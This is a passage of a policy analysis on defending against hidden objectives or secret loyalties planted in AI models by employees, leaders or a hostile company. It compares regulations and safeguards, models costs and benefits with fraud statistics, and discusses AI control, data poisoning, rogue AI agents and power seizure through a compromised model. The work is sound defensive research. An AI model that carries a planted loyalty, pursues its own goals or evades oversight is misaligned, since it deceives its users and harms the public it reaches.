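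### What the current rules presume

Most of the present rules and promises assume that the company is broadly honest, but they differ in how much an outsider can verify.

| Rule or promise | Force | What an outsider can check | Culprit it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties in the AI Act | Documents and models that the European Commission requests | A company that hides a second model |
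| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Leaders who authorize the tampering |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law that takes effect in January 2027 | Similar plans and reports, with a state oversight office | Leaders who authorize the tampering |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Whatever the company agrees with its evaluator | Leaders who limit the evaluator's access |
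| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | Voluntary | Much of what its own risk assessors can see | A company acting as a whole |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Voluntary | Selected models, data and staff | Leaders who control the selection |

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) addresses insiders most directly. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to vet people who could gain access to unreleased weights, train staff to recognize insider threats and check training data for signs of tampering. These measures guard against dishonest people within an honest company. The AI Act itself relies less on the company's honesty. It lets the Commission demand documents, examine a model directly or through independent experts, and fine a developer that supplies misleading information. Those powers could expose a leader's lie if the Commission knew which models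 to ask about and asked the right question.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes by people inside or outside the company, though a change ordered by the chief executive might count as authorized. The law also penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require an independent audit, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors.

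Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused on auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private organizations certify developers' safety practices, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This is closer to Sarbanes-Oxley than SB 53 is, but certification was optional and developers could have chosen who certified them. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. These measures would help against dishonest auditors, but they wouldn't require developers to hire an auditor.

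California can also take a company to court after something goes wrong. In November 2026, it sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Lawyers can often force a company to hand over internal documents, which most evaluators can't do. But a well-hidden loyalty may never cause an incident that prompts anyone to sue.

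OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, signed the White House accord in September 2026. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the assessments meet those commitments. The quoted wording would allow both six evaluators with employee-level access and a six-week visit with interviews the company approved in advance.

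## How much of the risk each approach removes, and at what cost

A government can't pay for every safeguard at every AI company, and the cheaper ones tend to work best against the least powerful culprits. The table below compares the main safeguards. "Stops" means the culprit normally needs an accomplice, or has to fool a colleague, to get past the safeguard. "Hinders" means the safeguard makes tampering harder to do or easier to trace. "Does not affect" means it makes little or no difference.

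| Safeguard | One employee | A small group | Leaders | The whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | Stops | Hinders | Hinders | Does not affect |
| Records of data and model versions | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Does not affect |
| Monitoring staff and their AI agents | Hinders | Hinders | Does not affect | Does not affect |
| The company's own model audits | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Does not affect |
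| An outside signer for releases and exemptions | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Does not affect |
| Evaluators working inside the company | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Does not affect |
| Repeating parts of the training and accounting for all computing | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders |
| Comparing models from several companies | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders |
| Limits that the customer puts on the model | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders |

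"Hinders" covers a wide range of effects. Two-person approval seriously obstructs a small group but only inconveniences a chief executive, who can ask for an exemption.

The last row covers what Banerjee and Aarne call AI control, which means using a model safely even though it may be compromised. For example, a tax department could let the model draft advice but not send letters or change anyone's records, and have people review its most sensitive work. These measures reduce the damage a hidden objective can do, whoever planted it, but they don't prevent anyone from planting one. Banerjee and Aarne consider AI control the least developed of the defences they studied.

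### Adding up the benefit

Whether internal controls are enough depends on how much of the risk comes from employees and how much from leaders. Risk here means expected harm, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Leaders could account for most of the risk even if they rarely attack. If they made only 10% of the attempts, but each of those attempts did 20 times as much damage as an employee's, they would account for about 69% of the risk.

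To calculate the benefit of a set of safeguards, multiply each culprit's share of the risk by the fraction of that risk the safeguards remove, then add the results:

benefit = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + *s*₃*r*₃

Here *s* is a culprit's share of the risk and *r* is the fraction removed. The three terms stand for ordinary insiders (lone employees and small groups), leaders, and the whole company.

Suppose internal controls remove 80% of the risk from ordinary insiders, 20% of the risk from leaders and none of the risk from a hostile company, and adding oversight designed for a hostile company raises these figures to 85%, 70% and 60%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The table applies them to two guesses about where the risk comes from.

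| Culprit | Share of risk, case 1 | Removed by internal controls | Removed with hostile-company oversight | Share of risk, case 2 | Removed by internal controls | Removed with hostile-company oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insiders | 60% | 48% | 51% | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| Leaders | 30% | 6% | 21% | 60% | 12% | 42% |
| Whole company | 10% | 0% | 6% | 20% | 0% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | 54% | 78% | 100% | 28% | 71% |

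Internal controls provide about 69% of the full package's benefit in case 1 (54 out of 78), but only about 39% in case 2 (28 out of 71). The safeguards are equally effective in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from who the culprit is likely to be.

In both cases, leaders account for three times as much of the risk as the company as a whole. If that ratio stays the same, internal controls provide more than half the benefit whenever ordinary insiders account for more than a third of the risk. For internal controls to provide 80% of the benefit, ordinary insiders would have to account for about 76% of the risk.

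The result also depends on how well internal controls work. If they removed only 60% of the risk from ordinary insiders in case 1, and the full package still removed 85%, their share of the benefit would fall from 69% to about 54%.

The stronger oversight removes an extra 24 percentage points of the risk in case 1 and 43 in case 2. Most of that gain, 15 and 30 points respectively, comes from protection against leaders. Leaders also account for a larger share of the risk that remains once internal controls are in place. In case 1, those controls leave 46% of the original risk, and just over half of that comes from leaders. An overseer who was right to start with ordinary insiders should therefore turn to leaders next.

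### Comparing the benefit with the cost

Stronger oversight is worth adding when the extra expected harm it avoids is greater than its extra cost. That is, *dH* > *C*, where *H* is the expected harm per year without any safeguards, *d* is the extra fraction of that harm the oversight removes, and *C* is its extra cost per year.

Suppose the full package costs an extra $100 million a year for one company, roughly the price of continuous checks on one very large training run plus the auditors' fees. In case 1, it removes an extra 24% of the risk, so it is worth buying if *H* is more than about $417 million. In case 2, it removes an extra 43%, and the threshold is about $233 million. If the chance of a successful attack is 1% a year, the average successful attack would have to do about $42 billion of damage in case 1, or $23 billion in case 2, to justify the cost.

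A model that gives one businessman slightly better treatment probably wouldn't do much damage, but a compromised model that writes software for banks and government departments might. In the fictional attack that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, nobody discovers the tampering for nine months, and the victims have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which parts are safe.

The overseer should also consider options between internal controls and the full package. Suppose outside checks on the company's own controls cost $10 million a year and raise the fractions removed to 82%, 50% and 10%. Together, the controls and checks would remove about 65% of the total risk in case 1 and 48% in case 2. In case 1, adding the checks to internal controls is worthwhile if *H* is above about $89 million. Moving from the checks to the full package costs another $90 million and removes only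 another 13% of the risk, so it is worthwhile only if *H* is above about $700 million. In case 2, the thresholds are about $49 million and $400 million.

Some drawbacks, such as research delays and the risk that auditors leak secrets, are hard to put in dollars. So are some harms, such as a small group taking control of a government. The full package will probably pass the test for someone who sees even a small chance of such a takeover, but probably not for someone who expects only commercial favouritism.

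### What fraud statistics suggest about the shares

No one has counted attempts to plant hidden objectives, but investigators have counted frauds by employees of different ranks. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases from its members every two years. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases in which people misused their employer's money or property.

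| Rank | Share of cases | Median loss | Mean loss | Median duration | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 41% | $50,000 | $890,000 | 8 months | 24% |
| Managers | 41% | $125,000 | $1.2 million | 14 months | 32% |
| Owners and executives | 16% | $475,000 | $4.2 million | 23 months | 44% |

The last column is calculated from the number of cases and the mean loss at each rank. It is approximate, partly because ACFE capped the most extreme losses before averaging them.

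Executives committed about a sixth of the frauds but caused nearly half of the losses. If employees and managers represent ordinary insiders, then by the earlier formula internal controls provide about 85% of the full benefit when all frauds are weighted equally, and about 68% when they are weighted by dollars lost. The 68% figure is the better guide because risk includes the size of the harm. It is also close to the 69% in case 1, but the employer is the victim in the ACFE cases, so none of them involve a hostile company.

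These are only the frauds that investigators found. Executives' frauds lasted almost three times as long as employees' before anyone detected them, so investigators probably miss more frauds by executives. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud at large American companies stays hidden. It uses the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of those companies. After the Enron scandal, new auditors, journalists and investors examined Andersen's former clients much more closely than other companies.

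The method compares how often fraud came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies, counting only frauds that had begun before the scandal. Suppose fraud came to light at 6% of the former clients and 2% of the others. If fraud was equally common in both groups, normal scrutiny caught at most a third of it, because even the intense scrutiny of the former clients could have missed some.

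The real data also gave a detection rate of about one third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. From this, Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%. Securities fraud mainly means misleading investors. The cases are alleged frauds, because companies usually settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

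If investigators had found every fraud by employees and managers but only a third of those by executives, executives' share of the losses would rise from 44% to about 71%, and internal controls would provide about 51% of the full benefit. This is an extreme assumption, since many employees' frauds stay hidden too.

Dyck and colleagues also apply a cost test like the one above to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They estimate that fraud cost American shareholders $254 billion a year in 2004, while complying with the act cost $19.9 billion. The act would pay for itself if it reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to about 9%. They don't show that it did, but their calculation suggests that expensive oversight can be worthwhile even if it prevents only a small part of a large harm.

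### Why the figures transfer only partly to AI

An insider's rank probably matters more in financial fraud than in model tampering. A junior accountant can steal only from the accounts they handle, while a chief executive can misstate the whole company's profits. But if a junior engineer manages to poison the training data of a widely used model, the model reaches as many people as if the chief executive had done it. Ordinary insiders could therefore account for a larger share of the harm from tampering than from fraud.

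The culprits' motives also differ. Most fraudsters want money, whereas someone who plants a secret loyalty may want political power or may be working for a foreign state. ACFE's figures are almost no help in estimating how often foreign intelligence services recruit employees, and Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers. The risk looks more like case 1 if most states work through engineers, and more like case 2 if they recruit or pressure executives.

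Hidden objectives may also be harder to notice than fraud. ACFE found that tips exposed 43% of the frauds it studied, and that more than half of the tips came from employees. A colleague may notice missing money or unexplained spending, but a model with a secret loyalty can still pass its tests and work well for its users.

Neither source shows how often a whole company is hostile. A company that misleads investors may have two dishonest executives and thousands of honest employees. The 10% estimate is evidence against assuming that every company is honest with outsiders, but it doesn't mean that 10% of AI companies would plant a hidden objective. It also comes from American listed companies around 2000, and planting a secret loyalty is much stranger than exaggerating profits.

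The earlier example about approvals treated each person's malice as independent, and only about one in ten of its cases had two or more malicious employees. In ACFE's fraud figures, nearly half of the cases involved more than one culprit, though some of the accomplices were suppliers or customers. If collusion is as common among people who tamper with AI, requiring a second signature will help less than the example suggested.

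ACFE also found that median losses were 50% lower at organizations that used surprise audits and 53% lower at those that used software to monitor their data for signs of fraud. The controls may not account for all of the difference, since these organizations may have been better run in other ways. Still, neither figure is close to the 80% in the example. An AI company would need several controls that work well together to reach 80%.

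Investigators named a lack of controls as the main weakness in more than a quarter of executives' frauds, and override of existing controls in about a fifth. Basic controls might stop more leaders than one would expect. But organizations dismissed only 52% of the owners and executives they caught, compared with 75% of employees, and 12% of the owners and executives received no internal punishment. Leaders who expect this leniency are harder to deter.

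### Reasons to start with insiders

Many insider controls meant to prevent hidden objectives also restrain AI agents with their own goals, and tighter access makes the model harder to steal. If a $20 million programme prevents $15 million of expected losses from theft and rogue agents, it needs to prevent only another $5 million of harm from hidden objectives to break even.

The best reply is that the overlap is only partial. Securing the weights does little to stop someone who poisons the data, and a foreign agent may be much more capable than an ordinary rogue employee. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what developers should tell regulators, notes that even leading developers acknowledge they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. For those insiders, the 80% in the example is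 probably too high. Outside auditors who check for deception may also find careless security or an unreported dangerous ability.

Companies also have good reasons to cooperate with controls on insiders. An honest company doesn't want its model to work for someone else, and a scandal would damage its reputation. It can introduce the controls without giving outsiders its data or waiting for a new law.

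But a dishonest chief executive has the same reasons to support these controls, because they keep other people from giving the model secret loyalties while leaving the executive able to do so. An overseer therefore shouldn't treat a company's enthusiasm for monitoring its staff as evidence that its leaders are honest. Also, not every company will do enough voluntarily. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will get the research and engineering funded, and want the government to help.

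The most practical argument for presuming rogue insiders is that many of the tools already exist. Software companies routinely require two approvals and sign their files, whereas Brundage and colleagues expected the more demanding kinds of outside audit to take until at least 2027, even if investment began soon. Good records are needed whether the threat is a rogue insider or the company itself. Lamerton and Roger call monitoring of the training dataset a primary line of defence, and neither the company nor an outside verifier can search data that the company didn't keep.

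Existing tools may not work well against a skilled culprit, though. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing this by having teams from the intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems and private security firms try to poison their models. The results could replace the guessed 80% with a measured figure. The argument from existing tools also supports some of the outside checks, since a company could start sending an auditor a daily hash of its log at very little cost.

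### Reasons to prepare for a hostile company

The main objection to guarding against insiders first is that the worst outcomes may come from leaders. If a chief executive could use a secretly loyal model to seize power, even a small chance of this could outweigh many lesser attacks by employees. A programme that reduced the number of attacks by 80% might then leave most of the expected harm in place.

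Supporters of starting with insiders can reply that leaders need employees' help until AI systems can do most of the research, so an engineer working for a foreign state may be the more immediate threat. This is a good reason to start with insiders, but not to guard only against them. As AI systems take over more of the work, the risk may shift from something like case 1 towards case 2, so the overseer should repeat the calculation regularly.

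A presumption of honesty may also be hard to abandon later. Suppose a regulator accepts companies' own certificates for five years, then asks one company for independent access to its data centres. The company will treat the request as an accusation, and its lawyers will point out that nothing in its record justifies one. By then the company may also be richer and more politically powerful.

The regulator could avoid much of this by setting the conditions for stronger oversight in advance and applying them to every company. For example, the rules could require outside checks on computing once AI systems lead half of a developer's research. Financial auditors already treat management override as a risk at every company, so they can test for it without accusing anyone. Forethought adds that even powerful leaders have reason to agree to such rules while nobody knows who will come out ahead,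 because the rules protect each of them from the others. But a regulator can still weaken the conditions when the time comes, especially if the companies lobby against them.

If an overseer waits until a company looks suspicious before building a way to verify its training, the tools may not be ready in time. Tamper-proof hardware may take years to design and install, and auditors need time to learn the work.

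The strongest argument against developing a verification system early is that AI chips and training methods change quickly, so a system built for today's data centres might not work in five years. But developing a system costs much less than using it at every company. Suppose development costs $50 million, there is a 20% chance that an overseer will need the system, and having it ready would then avoid $1 billion of harm. The expected benefit is $200 million. A 50% chance that the design will be obsolete by then would reduce this to $100 million, still twice the cost. The overseer could also pay for the work in stages, and stop if early prototypes fail or companies change to hardware that the system can't check.
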